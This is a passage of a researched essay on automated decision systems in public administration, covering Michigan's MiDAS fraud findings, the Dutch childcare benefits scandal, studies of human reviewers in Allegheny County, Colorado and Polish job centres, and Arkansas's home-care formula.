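Penalties and interest went into a state fund. Kohl reports that the fund had grown from $3 million to more than $69 million about a year after the launch. MIRS cites a 2015 legislative estimate of $102.5 million, and Michigan Public's *State review* puts the fund at about $155 million in 2016, when legislators took $10 million from it to help balance the state budget.

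These figures show that the state had a financial incentive, but they do not prove that it set out to accuse innocent people for profit. The fund also held penalties from people who had committed fraud, and many of the falsely accused had not yet paid anything. The agency owed a refund in only 13% of the reversals in its May count. Michigan Capitol Confidential reports that a later state audit found that the agency, relying on incorrectly programmed software, had set penalties too low about half the time and might have missed $840 million.

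The incentives do help explain how the agency treated warnings. Stephen Geskey, who ran its policy unit, testified that he had advised against the fraud logic trees and that nobody acted on his advice. The court's *Opinion and Order on Motions for Summary Judgment* leaves open which director received it. Sharon Moffett-Massey, the director from 2014, ordered the automatic fraud decisions to stop in August 2015 after staff told her that the system was finding fraud too often. Staff who saw many cases had noticed a pattern that reviewing files one at a time under the logic trees would not have corrected.

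When a federal official told Moffett-Massey the next month that an automated system could not make a fraud determination, she replied that the federal manuals contained no such limit. An agency spokesman blamed inaccurate information from employers and insisted that nothing was wrong with the system, according to WDET's *Feds say Michigan Must Reopen Unemployment Fraud Cases*.

### The lawsuits and the replacement

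A federal lawsuit, *Zynda v. Arwood*, began in April 2015, four months before the automatic decisions stopped. That November, the Department of Labor found that the Unemployment Insurance Agency's practices violated federal law. It also rejected the argument that a state statute barred Michigan from reopening old cases. The agency settled *Zynda* in early 2017. According to *Unemployment Insurance Agency reaches agreement in suit over computer-determined fraud cases* (2017), it agreed to have staff investigate, obtain wage records that it could match to particular weeks, send fraud findings by post as well as email, and delay collection during appeals. That July, the state dropped criminal charges against 186 people (Associated Press, 2017).

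Michigan also banned fraud findings based solely on discrepancies a computer had identified, and cut the maximum penalty to 100%. The reforms changed the data, the role of staff and the law at about the same time, so any later improvement cannot be attributed to any one of these changes.

The accused had more trouble winning compensation. In the suit Cahoo and others brought against officials and contractors, Lawson saw strong evidence that MiDAS had denied people basic due process, but he refused to let them sue as a class because some had never received a notice while others had ignored theirs. Someone had opened Cahoo's online account 22 times between the questionnaire and the finding. In 2023 an appeals court held that Moffett-Massey and Geskey were immune from the remaining claims. The court reasoned in *Cahoo v. SAS Institute, Inc* (published by FindLaw) that the four remaining plaintiffs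 had received notices and a chance to appeal before the state took any money, and that no earlier ruling clearly made this unlawful.

Grant Bauserman's case in the state courts went further. He had protested on time against a demand for $19,910, but the agency seized his tax refund anyway and only later declared its findings void. In *Bauserman v Unemployment Insurance Agency* (2022), the Michigan Supreme Court ruled four to three that people could claim damages from the state for violations of their constitutional right to due process. The state then settled for $20 million. Carr reports in *Case Over the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's Faulty Automated System Finally Settled* that a court approved the deal in January 2024 for about 3,000 people, an average of roughly $6,700 each before any legal costs. The settlement was separate from the $20.8 million the agency had agreed to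 refund after its own review.

A legal clinic's director told state senators in 2020 that the agency was still trying to collect from close to 20,000 of the people MiDAS had charged. The agency's review had not overturned a similar number of findings, 18,856.

MiDAS stayed in use, with staff reviewing every fraud accusation. When claims surged in the spring of 2020, it flagged 540,000 of 1.7 million claims for possible fraud, and the agency froze payments for weeks or months. Police warned that criminals might have falsified more than 100,000 claims, but requiring a person to confirm fraud did not help honest claimants pay their rent while they waited for a review. The agency had resolved 445,000 of the flagged claims by early July.

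In November 2022 the agency chose uFACTS, a $78 million system from the consulting firm Deloitte, to replace its old claims technology. The agency's *Audit of unemployment claims processing ignores context* (2023) promises a "human-centered design", easier access to data and quicker changes to the software. The director planned to have the system running by 2025.

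## The Dutch childcare benefits scandal: harm with officials in the process

In Michigan, software alone made most of the fraud findings that were later reviewed. The Dutch tax authority used its risk model only to select which childcare benefit applications to check, and an official decided each selected case. The authority still wrongly treated tens of thousands of parents as fraudsters, often demanding back everything it had paid them. The Dutch government resigned over the scandal in January 2021.

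Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) explains that childcare benefit refunds between 33.3% and 96% of the cost of registered childcare, with the highest share going to parents with the lowest incomes. Toeslagen, the tax authority's benefits office, pays the benefit in advance, usually before it can check the application, and settles the final amount later. Politicians chose this design to get money to parents quickly, but it left the scheme open to fraud and exposed parents to large repayment demands.

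### How the model chose applications

Toeslagen used a predictive model from April 2013 to November 2019 to find applications likely to contain errors. *De verwerking van de nationaliteit van aanvragers van kinderopvangtoeslag*, a July 2020 report by the Dutch data protection authority (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens), describes how the model worked. A letter to parliament from the junior finance minister (Staatssecretaris van Financiën, 2021) adds detail.

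1. Staff gave the model examples of correct and incorrect applications, along with dozens of indicators, such as the number of children at an address or the distance to the nursery.
2. The model worked out which indicators best separated the correct examples from the incorrect ones, and produced a scorecard that assigned points to each.
3. Every month, before the payment run, the software added up the points for each application to give a risk score.
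4. The highest-scoring new applications and changes went to officials, as far as staff numbers allowed.
5. Toeslagen held back the payment until an official had dealt with the case, usually after asking the parent for documents.

The official could not see which indicators had produced the score. Parents who asked what was wrong often got no answer, according to Amnesty International.

It is unclear how many childcare cases the model sent to officials. Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens reports that officials received the 100 highest-scoring applications each month, but also cites a statement by Toeslagen that they checked, in principle, every application scoring above 0.8. According to a later letter to parliament, Staatssecretaris van Financiën (2022), officials handled the cases of about 79,000 people selected by the model between 2014 and 2019. That figure includes rent benefit, for which Toeslagen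 also used the model. A hundred childcare cases a month would total only 7,200 over six years, so either most of the 79,000 were rent cases or officials took far more than 100 childcare cases a month.

The model's training examples were also a problem. Some of the earliest came from the predecessor of a fraud register called FSV. Staff also put about half the people whom Toeslagen had entered in FSV on a "supervision list", and for a long time all their applications went to an official. The ministry could not explain why some people were on the list and others were not. The officials' conclusions about these people were then added to the model's training examples. Until late 2019, officials could treat a whole application as unjustified because of one small fault, so the model was partly learning who was likely to be penalised under a harsh rule.

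### How nationality entered the process

One indicator in the model recorded whether the applicant was a Dutch citizen. Applicants with both Dutch and another nationality counted as Dutch. The tax authority said it had used the indicator since 2013, and the regulator could document its use from March 2016 to October 2018. The director of Toeslagen told the regulator that not being Dutch raised the risk score but was never enough by itself to produce a high one.

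The model also used the age of a person's citizen service number, which the ministry's documentation described as a way to tell how long someone had been in the country. The State Secretary for Finance acknowledged in 2022 that this indicator, too, could be linked to nationality.

The answer to the citizenship question changed the score, so it is hard to accept the government's statement to Amnesty International that considering citizenship did not make nationality a risk factor. When it made that statement, the regulator had already found the indicator discriminatory, and the finance minister had accepted the regulator's findings.

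Nationality played a more direct part in investigations of organised fraud. In 2013 the tax authority set up a team, known by its Dutch initials, CAF, to look for people who organised fraud on behalf of others. The team often investigated childcare agencies, and Toeslagen could then review all the parents who used an agency under investigation. A tip might concern implausible hours or many people logging in from one internet address. Staff would then look up the parents involved in the database and retrieve their nationalities, including second nationalities, on the theory that a group with a shared background was more likely to be organised.

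Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens' *Besluit tot boeteoplegging* (2021), which imposed fines for these practices, counts 213 such searches between May 2018 and February 2019. Staff requested nationality data in all of them. In 2014, staff twice retrieved data on every applicant of a given nationality, once for 6,074 Ghanaians and once for 363 Bulgarians. The regulator found nothing in the search results to support the idea that nationality was relevant to detecting fraud.

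These investigations had some connection to the model. In December 2021 the ministry told parliament that CAF investigations had not used the model. Four months later the ministry corrected this, because a screening team involved in starting the investigations had received the risk scores and could pass them on. The regulator had already reported in July 2020 that staff occasionally requested the scores when following up a fraud tip.

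Officials handling individual claims could also see a second nationality on their screens. In a written answer to the Tweede Kamer, the lower house of parliament, the government said that these officials had not selected people on that basis and that the regulator had not found that they had.

### How a small error became a large debt

Once an official had a file, the biggest danger to the parent was Toeslagen's interpretation of the law. If a parent had not paid the full personal contribution, or a signature was missing from the childcare contract, Toeslagen could decide she was entitled to no benefit and demand back everything it had paid her.

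Suppose childcare costs *C* a year, the benefit covers a share *s* of it, and the parent can prove that she paid the provider *P*, including the benefit she passed on. Under the all-or-nothing rule, and under a proportional one, the debt whenever *P* is less than *C* would be

$$D_{\text{all}}=sC,\qquad D_{\text{prop}}=s(C-P)$$

The all-or-nothing rule fell hardest on the parents least able to pay. A low-income parent with childcare costs of €15,000 might receive a benefit of 96%, or €14,400, and owe the provider the remaining €600. If she paid only €400, a proportional rule would make her repay €192, but the all-or-nothing rule would make her repay the full €14,400, 75 times as much. A high-income parent with the same costs and a benefit of 33.3% who was also €200 short would have to repay about €5,000.

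A further label could make the debt unmanageable. According to Amnesty International, Toeslagen automatically assumed "deliberate intent or gross negligence" if it had labelled a parent a fraudster and she had received more than €10,000 a year or owed more than €3,000. She then lost the right to a payment plan based on what she could afford. Toeslagen used the €3,000 threshold to process thousands of requests for payment plans faster. The threshold replaced individual judgement, even though no predictive model was involved.

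The Council of State, the highest court for benefit disputes, upheld the all-or-nothing reading for years. On 23 October 2019 it ruled instead that Toeslagen could set the benefit in proportion to the costs a parent had paid. Parliament had not changed the provision in the meantime, so Toeslagen and the court could have read it more leniently earlier.

Political pressure explains part of the severity. Ministers and parliament had been pushing for tougher enforcement since 2011. Then it emerged that a criminal group had brought people from Bulgaria, registered them at Dutch addresses, collected benefits in their names and sent them home with a little cash. The tax authority also had to show that its new fraud detection methods recovered enough money to cover their cost. As with Robodebt's savings target, this gave the agency a financial reason to demand repayments, whether or not people owed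 them.

### The inquiries, the fines and the resignation

In 2017 the National Ombudsman criticised Toeslagen for treating 232 families with disproportionate harshness. A government-appointed advisory committee later concluded that Toeslagen had deliberately sought out the limits of enforcement and crossed them.

Parliament appointed its own committee in July 2020. In December it reported that parents had suffered an unprecedented injustice, and it blamed the legislature and the courts as well as the tax authority. Mark Rutte's cabinet resigned on 15 January 2021 and admitted that Toeslagen had been more likely to investigate people with a foreign or second nationality. The resignation had limited political consequences, because an election was already scheduled for two months later and Rutte returned as prime minister afterwards. In February 2024, a broader parliamentary inquiry again faulted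 lawmakers, government and courts, and warned that a similar scandal could still happen.

The data protection authority examined a narrower question, the use of nationality. In November 2021 it imposed three fines on the finance minister, totalling €2.75 million:

| Violation | Fine |
|---|---|
| Keeping the second nationalities of Dutch citizens without need | €750,000 |
| Using nationality in the risk model | €1,000,000 |
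| Using nationality in organised-fraud investigations | €1,000,000 |

The regulator thought the violations had probably affected hundreds of thousands of people, and possibly more than a million. In April 2022 it added a fine of €3.7 million over FSV, which held information on at least 244,273 people and 30,000 entrepreneurs. Fines like these embarrass a ministry, but they are a weak financial deterrent because they move public money from one part of the state to another.

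The regulator had been slow to uncover the facts because the tax authority misled it. When the regulator asked about nationality in July 2017, the head of the tax authority wrongly replied that Toeslagen held no data on the second nationalities of Dutch applicants and did not use nationality to select people for checks. Toeslagen corrected this only in April 2019.

Amnesty International judged that the model amounted to racial profiling and called for a ban on using nationality or ethnicity in risk scores. It also described the model as a small part of the scandal and did not attribute all the harm to it. That caution is sensible because many parents came under suspicion through CAF. It is unclear how many of the wronged families the model had selected.

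### What a better model could have changed

Removing nationality from the model would have ended one form of unlawful discrimination, and would have been worth doing even if the number of wrongful debts had stayed the same. The regulator also proposed a more accurate indicator, based on whether the applicant had a legal right to the benefit. This indicator would have treated a Dutch citizen, a registered EU citizen and a foreigner with a valid residence permit alike.

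Removing an indicator might well have left the number of wrongful debts unchanged, because staff numbers largely determined how many files officials opened. It would mostly have changed whose files they were. The Staatssecretaris van Financiën argues that people the model selected would probably have stayed in the highest-risk group if a single characteristic had been different, because they stood out on many others. The childcare applicants it selected had an average family income of €20,956, against €70,426 among all recipients, and only 23% had a partner, against 86%.

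This argument relies on group averages, but nationality could still have been decisive for someone just above the cut-off. Rerunning the model on the old applications without the indicator would have been a better test.

Staff dropped the nationality indicator from the model in October 2018 because it no longer helped to predict errors, and they went on using the model for another year. For most of that year, parents whose applications it selected still faced the all-or-nothing rule. A perfectly accurate model would not have protected them either, because it would have correctly predicted that an official would find a fault.

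### What better-informed officials could have changed

Officials had some discretion. They decided whether to request a few documents or complete records for a longer period, and they could label a parent a fraudster. If they had known that a high score reflected, say, an unusual number of people at the address, they could have asked only about that. They could also have told parents which document was missing, even without access to the model. Many parents with a missing signature or receipt could then have supplied it before the omission led to a debt.

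An explanation of the score might also have exposed the discrimination sooner, since an official who saw "not a Dutch citizen" among the reasons could have objected. But some officials already saw nationality in the fraud searches, and the practice continued for years. A few used openly prejudiced language, such as "Antillean nest" for families with Caribbean roots. Explanations would not have been enough without a rule against using nationality.

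Better information about the score would have helped least where a parent really had underpaid her contribution. A careful official would have found the €200 gap in the example and, under the interpretation of the law that the courts had approved, could still have demanded €14,400. A later comparison of applications selected by the model with those selected in other ways found no sign that officials had treated the model's selections more severely, though they more often marked those applicants for different treatment in future. The officials' instructions could have produced harsh decisions in both groups.

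### What only the law and the courts could change

The Council of State's 2019 ruling removed the legal basis for the largest debts, regardless of how Toeslagen had selected the people who owed them. This is the strongest evidence in the case for institutional reform, but it cannot show how much later improvement came from the ruling, because Toeslagen stopped using the model only weeks afterwards.

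The same court had also kept the rule in place. Its rulings applied generally, unlike the tribunal rulings against Robodebt, and for years this made matters worse because each one confirmed to Toeslagen that its reading was lawful. A right of appeal protects people from a harsh rule only if judges are willing to question the rule. The legislature could have acted without waiting for the judges, and in 2020 it added a hardship clause that lets Toeslagen depart from the rules when the result would be seriously unfair.

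### Compensation and reform in 2025 and 2026

In December 2020 the government promised at least €30,000 to every parent whom Toeslagen had wrongly accused of fraud. By mid-2021 about 42,000 people had come forward and 19,000 had received the money. Amnesty International found the process slow and nearly unworkable, and criticised it for offering no specific redress for discrimination. Nearly 70,000 parents had applied by the deadline at the end of 2023. By 2025 the government had recognised more than 40,000 of them as victims, but it was still assessing claims for losses above the flat payment.

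Under the most far-reaching reform, still only planned as of 2025, the government would pay most childcare costs directly to providers from 2029. Working parents would no longer receive large advances that they might have to repay, which would remove the source of these debts whatever software the tax authority used.

Supervision of the tax authority has since become stricter. In August 2025, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens' *Verzoek tot het maken van een plan* (2025) urged it to draw up a plan for testing its automated selection tools against the European rule on solely automated decisions. The regulator's closer supervision, begun in mid-2024, was still under way in May 2026, when Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens' *BSN in betalingskenmerken en vorderingsnummers* (2026) questioned the use of citizen service numbers in payment references. That same month, a commission called for a halt to data-driven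 fraud profiling because of the risk of discrimination, according to NL Times' *recipients of childcare benefits with dual nationality* (2026).

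## Do human reviewers catch errors? Allegheny County and other studies

Dutch officials could not see why the risk model had picked a parent, so they had little chance of noticing a faulty score. Child-welfare workers in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, also received only a score, but they could look up the records behind it. When a fault made some scores wrong, the workers partly corrected for it, which is among the best evidence that human oversight can work.

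### The fault in the Allegheny tool

When somebody phones the county's hotline about a child, a call worker decides whether to send an investigator. In August 2016 the county gave these workers the Allegheny Family Screening Tool, which uses one model to estimate how likely a child is to be placed outside the home and another to estimate how likely somebody is to report the child again. The tool converts each estimate to a score from 1 to 20 and shows the worker the highest score of any child in the call. If a child's placement score is 18 or more, a "mandatory" label appears, and a worker who does not want to investigate needs a supervisor's approval.

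The county later discovered that some database queries had been returning zeros in place of real values, so workers had sometimes seen the wrong score. Researchers could not ethically have planted such errors in real child-abuse cases. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) used the accident to study what workers did when the scores they saw differed from those the tool should have shown. The study excluded calls that the law required the county to investigate and families already under investigation, which left 11,802 calls from 2015 to 2017, some of them from before the tool was introduced.

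Workers investigated 66% of the cases with a mandatory label, but only 57% of those that carried the label by mistake. The gap between correctly and mistakenly labelled cases is somewhat larger, because the 66% includes both. If a quarter of the labels were wrong, for example, workers would have rejected about 31% of the correct labels, compared with 43% of the wrong ones.

Workers did better with scores that were too low. Among cases with a displayed score of 11 to 15, they investigated almost 60% of those that should have scored higher and around 30% of the rest. Cases that should have carried the mandatory label were about equally likely to be investigated whatever the screen showed, even when the displayed placement score was more than 12 points too low. The extra visits also seem to have been worthwhile, since in the same 11-to-15 band investigators offered services to more than half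 of the families with scores that were too low, compared with 15% of the other families they visited.

The workers took some account of the tool. The share of cases they investigated among those that deserved the mandatory label, or would have deserved it before the tool arrived, rose from 58% to 71%. The overall share of calls they investigated stayed at around 45%, probably because the county was already investigating as many families as it had staff for.

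De-Arteaga and colleagues attribute the result mainly to workers having heard the call and still being able to search the county's records. If the tool wrongly counted a family's earlier contacts as zero, the worker could find the real history in those records. The workers had also learned to make these decisions before there was a score, and newer staff might not do as well.

These findings call for caution, partly because the study measures workers against the corrected score, which is only a prediction. Most of the errors were small, so many cases with a mistaken label may have been ones that should have had scores just below the threshold, and investigating 57% of them does not necessarily show automation bias. The workers also seem to have compensated one case at a time without noticing that the tool was broken.

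Workers were much worse at spotting scores that were too high than scores that were too low. Outside the highest scores, they showed no clear tendency to correct scores that were too high. This is the study's most important limit for benefit systems, because a false accusation of fraud is the same kind of error. Such accusations harmed people in Australia, Michigan and the Netherlands, but the study's best results concern the opposite error.

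### Workers and racial disparities

A correctly calculated score can still burden one group more than others. Cheng and colleagues reported in 2022 that Allegheny workers had reduced the racial disparity the tool would have produced on its own. *Extended Analysis of "How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions"* (Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues, 2022) repeats the full analysis with better data that the county later sent the researchers. The corrected figures cover calls where workers had a choice.

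| Who decided | Black children investigated | White children investigated | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workers before the tool | 50.5% | 42.7% | 7.8 |
| Workers with the tool | 50.2% | 43.1% | 7.1 |
| The tool alone (hypothetical) | 67.9% | 50.0% | 17.9 |

The workers' gap is less than half the tool's, which supports the original claim. But the gap was barely larger before the county introduced the tool. The workers prevented the tool from making the disparity worse, but the workers and the tool together did little to reduce it.

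The hypothetical rule would also have required investigating far more families. It selects every child whom the tool rated high risk, or 58% of all the children, and the county might not have had enough staff to investigate them all. A stricter rule that covered only the mandatory cases would have selected 32.5% of Black children and 20.8% of white children. That gap is smaller in percentage points but larger in proportion, so the additional investigations do not account for the tool's disparity.

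The new data also reversed the result on accuracy. In the first analysis, the tool alone was more accurate than workers using it (51.0% to 46.5%). In the second, the workers were more accurate (50.4% to 48.4%). Stapleton and colleagues no longer draw any conclusion about which is more accurate. They also doubt that the comparison is fair to the workers, because it judges them by the outcomes the tool was built to predict, while they were trying to decide something broader. An investigation can itself change whether a child later enters foster care.

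### Polish job centres: an override that clerks rarely used

Clerks in Poland's job centres also had the power to reject a computer's result, but they hardly ever did. From 2014, software sorted unemployed people into three profiles, which determined what help they could apply for. AlgorithmWatch's *Poland* describes how it worked:

1. The clerk entered eight facts at registration, such as age, gender, disability and time out of work.
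2. The clerk then asked a series of questions and matched each answer to a fixed list. The question about the main obstacle to finding work had 22 possible answers.
3. The software scored 24 pieces of information and assigned a profile.
4. The clerk accepted the profile or changed it.

The first profile was for people who could probably find work with little help. The second covered about two thirds of the unemployed and received the most resources. The third was for people with serious difficulties such as chronic illness or addiction. Job centres had little to offer this group in practice, so a mistake could deprive someone of a training place. HIIG, a Berlin research institute, says 33% of the unemployed were in the third profile.

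Early statistics indicated that clerks changed just under one profile in 100. If one profile in ten was wrong, the clerks would have corrected fewer than a tenth of the wrong profiles, even if every change fixed a real mistake.

In the government's own evaluation, 44% of job centres said profiling was useless in their daily work and 80% wanted the system changed. But clerks still had reasons to accept the computer's answer. According to AlgorithmWatch, they mostly lacked the time to consider each decision, and they also feared trouble with their supervisors if somebody later questioned a change. Accepting the answer also suited the labour ministry, which had presented the profile as advice but wanted job centres to make more uniform decisions.

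The 1% figure also leaves out some of what clerks did. Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska (2022), in *When a Human Says "No" to a Computer*, used interviews, documents and statistics to study why clerks who disliked the algorithm still would not overrule it. They found that some clerks worked around the system without openly correcting it. Clerks had an opportunity to do this in the profiling interview, where they chose which of the 22 answers best matched what a person had said. An informal adjustment might help the person being profiled, but it leaves no record of the error, and the ministry would see a profile that the clerk had apparently accepted.

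Practice also varied between offices. In many, the computer effectively made the decision, while in others the profile was one part of a longer assessment. Automation bias alone cannot easily explain this variation, because every office used the same software. Earlier research had concentrated on the mental habits that lead people to rely too much on computers. *How Context Matters*, a 2025 study of the Polish system, found that policy, the organisation, professional norms and the technology also shaped how closely clerks oversaw the algorithm.

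The unemployed could not make up for the lack of overrides, because the law gave them no right to learn how the software had reached its result or to demand that a person reconsider it. The ministry refused to release the algorithm until an administrative court ruled against the ministry in 2016, according to *Changing social citizenship through information technology*. The state audit office found that the system was ineffective and could discriminate, because single mothers, disabled people and rural residents were more likely to be assigned to the third profile.

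In 2018 the Constitutional Court ruled that parliament, not the government, should have decided what data the tool could use. The government then moved to abolish the system by December 2019. The ruling did not concern the accuracy of any profile, but it helped to end a system that had stayed in place through four years of human review.

### Automation bias and selective acceptance

Psychologists first studied automation bias in places like aircraft cockpits. They distinguish *omission errors*, in which a person misses a problem because the computer did not flag it, from *commission errors*, in which a person acts on a false flag despite evidence against it. In this research, which De-Arteaga and colleagues review, people relied on computers more when a task was complex and time was short, and less when they expected to be held accountable for the result. Other experiments found the opposite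 tendency, *algorithm aversion*, in which people stop trusting a tool after seeing it make mistakes, even if it is more accurate than they are.

In online experiments published in 2019, Ben Green and Yiling Chen asked members of the public to estimate how likely criminal defendants were to commit another offence or miss their court date, and showed some of them a model's risk score. Seeing the score improved participants' estimates, but they still did worse than the model alone. In response to the score, they also raised their estimates more for Black defendants and lowered them more for white ones. Based partly on such research, Green concluded in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) that people cannot reliably do what oversight policies require of them.

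These participants had no expertise and saw only a short description of the defendant, whereas an Allegheny worker had information from a phone call and a database. The experiments are therefore good evidence about reviewers who have no more information than the computer, but weaker evidence about reviewers who have information it lacks.

Another set of experiments tested whether people defer to computers in particular, or to any advice that fits what they already believe. Participants saw a prediction of a teacher's performance that contradicted other evidence about the teacher. Some were told it came from an algorithm, others from a human expert. Participants were no more likely to follow the algorithm than the expert, so there was no sign of automation bias.

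The researchers then varied the teacher's ethnic background. Participants were more inclined to follow a prediction of poor performance if the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped minority, whether the advice came from an algorithm or a person. This *selective acceptance* differs from automation bias because the reviewer does disagree with the computer, but more readily for some people than others.

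When the researchers repeated the experiment with Dutch civil servants, the effect of the stereotype did not appear, and the civil servants showed no automation bias. The researchers ran this version shortly after the childcare benefits scandal and suggested that the publicity had made officials more alert to discrimination. That is plausible, but the stereotype effect may also be less robust than the earlier experiment implied.

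Courts provide some evidence from outside the laboratory. Research on bail decisions in Kentucky, which De-Arteaga and colleagues cite, found that judges overrode low and moderate risk scores more often for Black defendants than for white ones. In Maryland, where clerical mistakes produced wrong sentencing recommendations, judges tended to follow mistakenly lenient recommendations for violent offenders and to discount mistakenly harsh ones. To detect patterns like these, an agency would need to know whose results officials changed and in which direction, as well as the total number of overrides.

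### A randomised trial in Colorado

The older studies leave open whether reviewers and software together help the people they decide about. *Better Together* (Grimon and Mills, 2025) tested this with a randomised trial involving 4,681 children in a large Colorado county. The trial is closer to real government work than the online experiments and has a stronger design than the Allegheny studies.

Teams of about five social workers met every weekday morning to discuss new reports of abuse or neglect and decide which families to investigate. For about half of the families, chosen at random, a team could also see a score from 1 to 20 that predicted how likely each child was to enter foster care within two years. The model relied mostly on the family's past contact with child protection and used no information about the new allegation. Teams did not have to consult the score, but according to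 their notes, they did so in at least 73% of cases where they could. The trial ran from November 2020 to March 2022, and the researchers followed the children through statewide hospital records.

Children whose teams had access to the score later had 21% fewer hospital visits for injuries. If the tool made no difference, a result at least that large would occur by chance about 7% of the time. The evidence is slightly firmer for a fall of 0.05 standard deviations in an index that combines six kinds of hospital visit associated with maltreatment. The share of children with extremely high values on this index dropped from 1.5% to about 0.6%.

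The teams achieved this by choosing better which children to investigate. They investigated about 30% of children with or without the tool, and were no more likely to pick those with high scores when they had it. Children they decided not to investigate came to less harm afterwards than similar children in the control group, and investigators found more injuries among the children they visited.

The likely explanation is that the score changed what the teams discussed. When they had it, their notes more often mentioned custody, siblings and recent changes in the family. Grimon and Mills suggest that a quick summary of the past let workers pay more attention to the current allegation. Nearly all the benefit came in harder cases, such as those where the notes expressed uncertainty or the discussion lasted at least 15 minutes. But any reminder to consider a family's history might have helped,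 whatever the score was.

The trial provides less evidence on whether people are needed to restrain the tool, because state law ruled out a group in which the tool decided alone. The researchers simulated such a group, assuming that the 30% of children with the highest scores would be investigated and making assumptions that favoured the tool. Teams with the tool still did slightly better over a realistic range, but the difference was too small to rule out chance. The simulated rule would also have led to more investigations of Hispanic and low-income children, with no sign that this would have made them safer.

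They also looked at whether a mandatory label like Allegheny's would have helped. Among children with a score of 20 whom the teams chose not to investigate, later harm was almost 0.6 standard deviations above average without the tool and 0.1 above with it. Teams using the tool were already finding most of the high-scoring children who needed a visit, so forcing them to investigate the rest would probably have achieved little.

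Access to the score seems to have reduced unnecessary investigations of low-risk Black children, which is encouraging, but the evidence is weak because the sample included only 170 Black children. Unlike the Allegheny fault, the trial did not directly test whether workers would notice a wrong score, because nobody altered the scores.

### When review works

In both Allegheny and Colorado, the workers had information that the software lacked, and they knew which information that was. In Colorado this was partly deliberate, since the agency kept the tool narrow and trained staff with examples in which the score was irrelevant. For example, a child with no history and a clear allegation of sexual abuse would get a low score, but the law required an investigation anyway.

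*Independent information* does not help much if officials are not allowed to reach a different answer from the software. Polish clerks met the people they were profiling in person, so they had plenty of information that the software lacked. In Michigan, investigators could contact the claimant but then had to apply the same logic trees as the computer. The agency later reversed 44% of the fraud findings that involved staff.

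That requires authority, which is easy to write into a policy. *Towards Effective Human Intervention in Algorithmic Decision-Making* (2025) defines human intervention as the work of someone with both the competence and the authority to change the output. The Polish clerks had that authority on paper. A formal statement that officials have the last word can also hide other weaknesses. According to one Dutch city's public register of algorithms, caseworkers use their own discretion alongside Avola, a rule-based tool for welfare eligibility. In *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance*, de Troya, Enbergs and colleagues (2026) asked eight people from the city, ombudsmen's offices and civil society groups to map the whole system. The participants identified hazards that the register alone did not reveal, including wrongful denials and decisions that applicants could not contest.

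Penalties for disagreeing also affect whether officials overrule the computer, though a small penalty need not stop them. Allegheny workers had to ask a supervisor before they could reject a mandatory label, and they still rejected a third of them. Asking for approval is probably tolerable where supervisors often grant it. Polish clerks risked having to defend a decision long after they had made it, which is vaguer and perhaps worse. Most officials will learn to accept the computer's result if accepting it never gets anyone into trouble.

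Time is part of the explanation in Poland, and the laboratory research also suggests that it matters. But good review need not be slow. Most discussions in Colorado took less than 15 minutes, and the score did not noticeably lengthen them. The teams there met regularly for the sole purpose of considering each case. They also decided as a group, which may have helped, although the trial did not compare groups with individuals.

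All of this may be harder to arrange when the software produces text. AUTO-WELF (2025), a research project on automation in welfare services, lists chatbots built on language models among the systems caseworkers now have to adapt to, and notes that new systems often change who is responsible for what. A risk score leaves the case file unchanged, but a busy caseworker may read only a language model's summary of the file, and if the summary omits a doctor's letter, she has no reason to look for it. De-Arteaga and colleagues had a similar worry in 2020, before such summaries were common. They thought that an explanation of the Allegheny score might have exposed the fault, but might also have discouraged workers from opening the original records.

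Expertise is one protection, and the European Data Protection Supervisor's *TechDispatch on human oversight of automated decision-making* (2025) lists it as a requirement for overseers. Testing overseers by planting errors in the summaries, with and without access to the original documents, would be better still.

The least tested condition is *feedback on outcomes*. It makes sense that reviewers would improve if they learned which of their decisions were wrong, but none of these studies shows it. In Colorado the benefit was about the same in each of the first three quarters of the trial, so there is no sign that the teams improved with practice. They also received little feedback. Social workers find out what happened to the families they investigate, but may never hear about a child they decided not to visit, and the teams could not see the hospital records that the researchers used. Benefit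 officials may also not learn of their errors, because someone they wrongly penalise may pay without appealing. An agency could provide some of this feedback by having a second team re-examine a random sample of decisions, including those nobody complained about, and send the results to the officials who made them.

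## Home-care algorithms that assessors cannot override: Arkansas and Australia

Polish clerks could overrule the computer but rarely did. Nurses in Arkansas, and later aged-care assessors in Australia, could not change the software's result, even if they had met the person and thought the result gave that person too little care. Both governments removed that power so that people with the same needs would receive the same help.

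### Arkansas replaces nurses' judgement with a formula

Arkansas pays for home care through Medicaid, the US public health programme for people on low incomes. Carers help older and disabled people to get out of bed, wash, eat and use the toilet, so that they can avoid moving into a nursing home. Until 2016, a state nurse visited each person and used her own judgement to decide how many hours of care they needed. The state's Department of Human Services then switched to a rule-based system adapted from Resource Utilization Groups, a classification that researchers had designed to sort patients by how much care they typically use. It worked like this:

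1. A nurse asked the person a long list of standard questions about health and daily life.
2. The software used about 60 of the answers to place the person in one of 23 groups.
3. The person received the number of hours that the department had fixed for that group.

Tammy Dobbs, who has cerebral palsy, had received 56 hours of home care a week. In 2016 the formula gave her 32, although her condition had not improved.

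The department had a reasonable argument for the change, since a nurse who had known someone for years might award more hours than a stranger would. The formula also raised some people's hours. But the classification only ranks groups by how much care they use relative to each other, so Arkansas officials had to decide for themselves how many hours were enough.

The formula also contained mistakes, which were discovered after people sued. The company that installed the software had used a version that did not account for diabetes. It also handled cerebral palsy wrongly, which affected hundreds of people, in most cases by lowering their hours. Other errors came from the questions, such as when an assessor recorded no foot problems for an amputee because his foot was missing.

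A nurse could see that someone like Dobbs needed more than 32 hours, but she could not award more or see how the software had combined the answers. A difference of one point on a few questions could cut someone's care by dozens of hours a month, and the nurse could not tell which questions those were.

Bradley Ledgerwood sued in 2017, along with other people whose hours the state had cut. Their lawyer was Kevin De Liban, who later co-wrote *Rethinking the Loop*. The Arkansas Supreme Court upheld a temporary order in their favour that November. In May 2018 a state judge, Wendell Griffen, barred the department from using the formula because the department had not properly followed the state law requiring it to tell the public about the change and invite comments. He then blocked an attempt to bring the formula back through an emergency rule.

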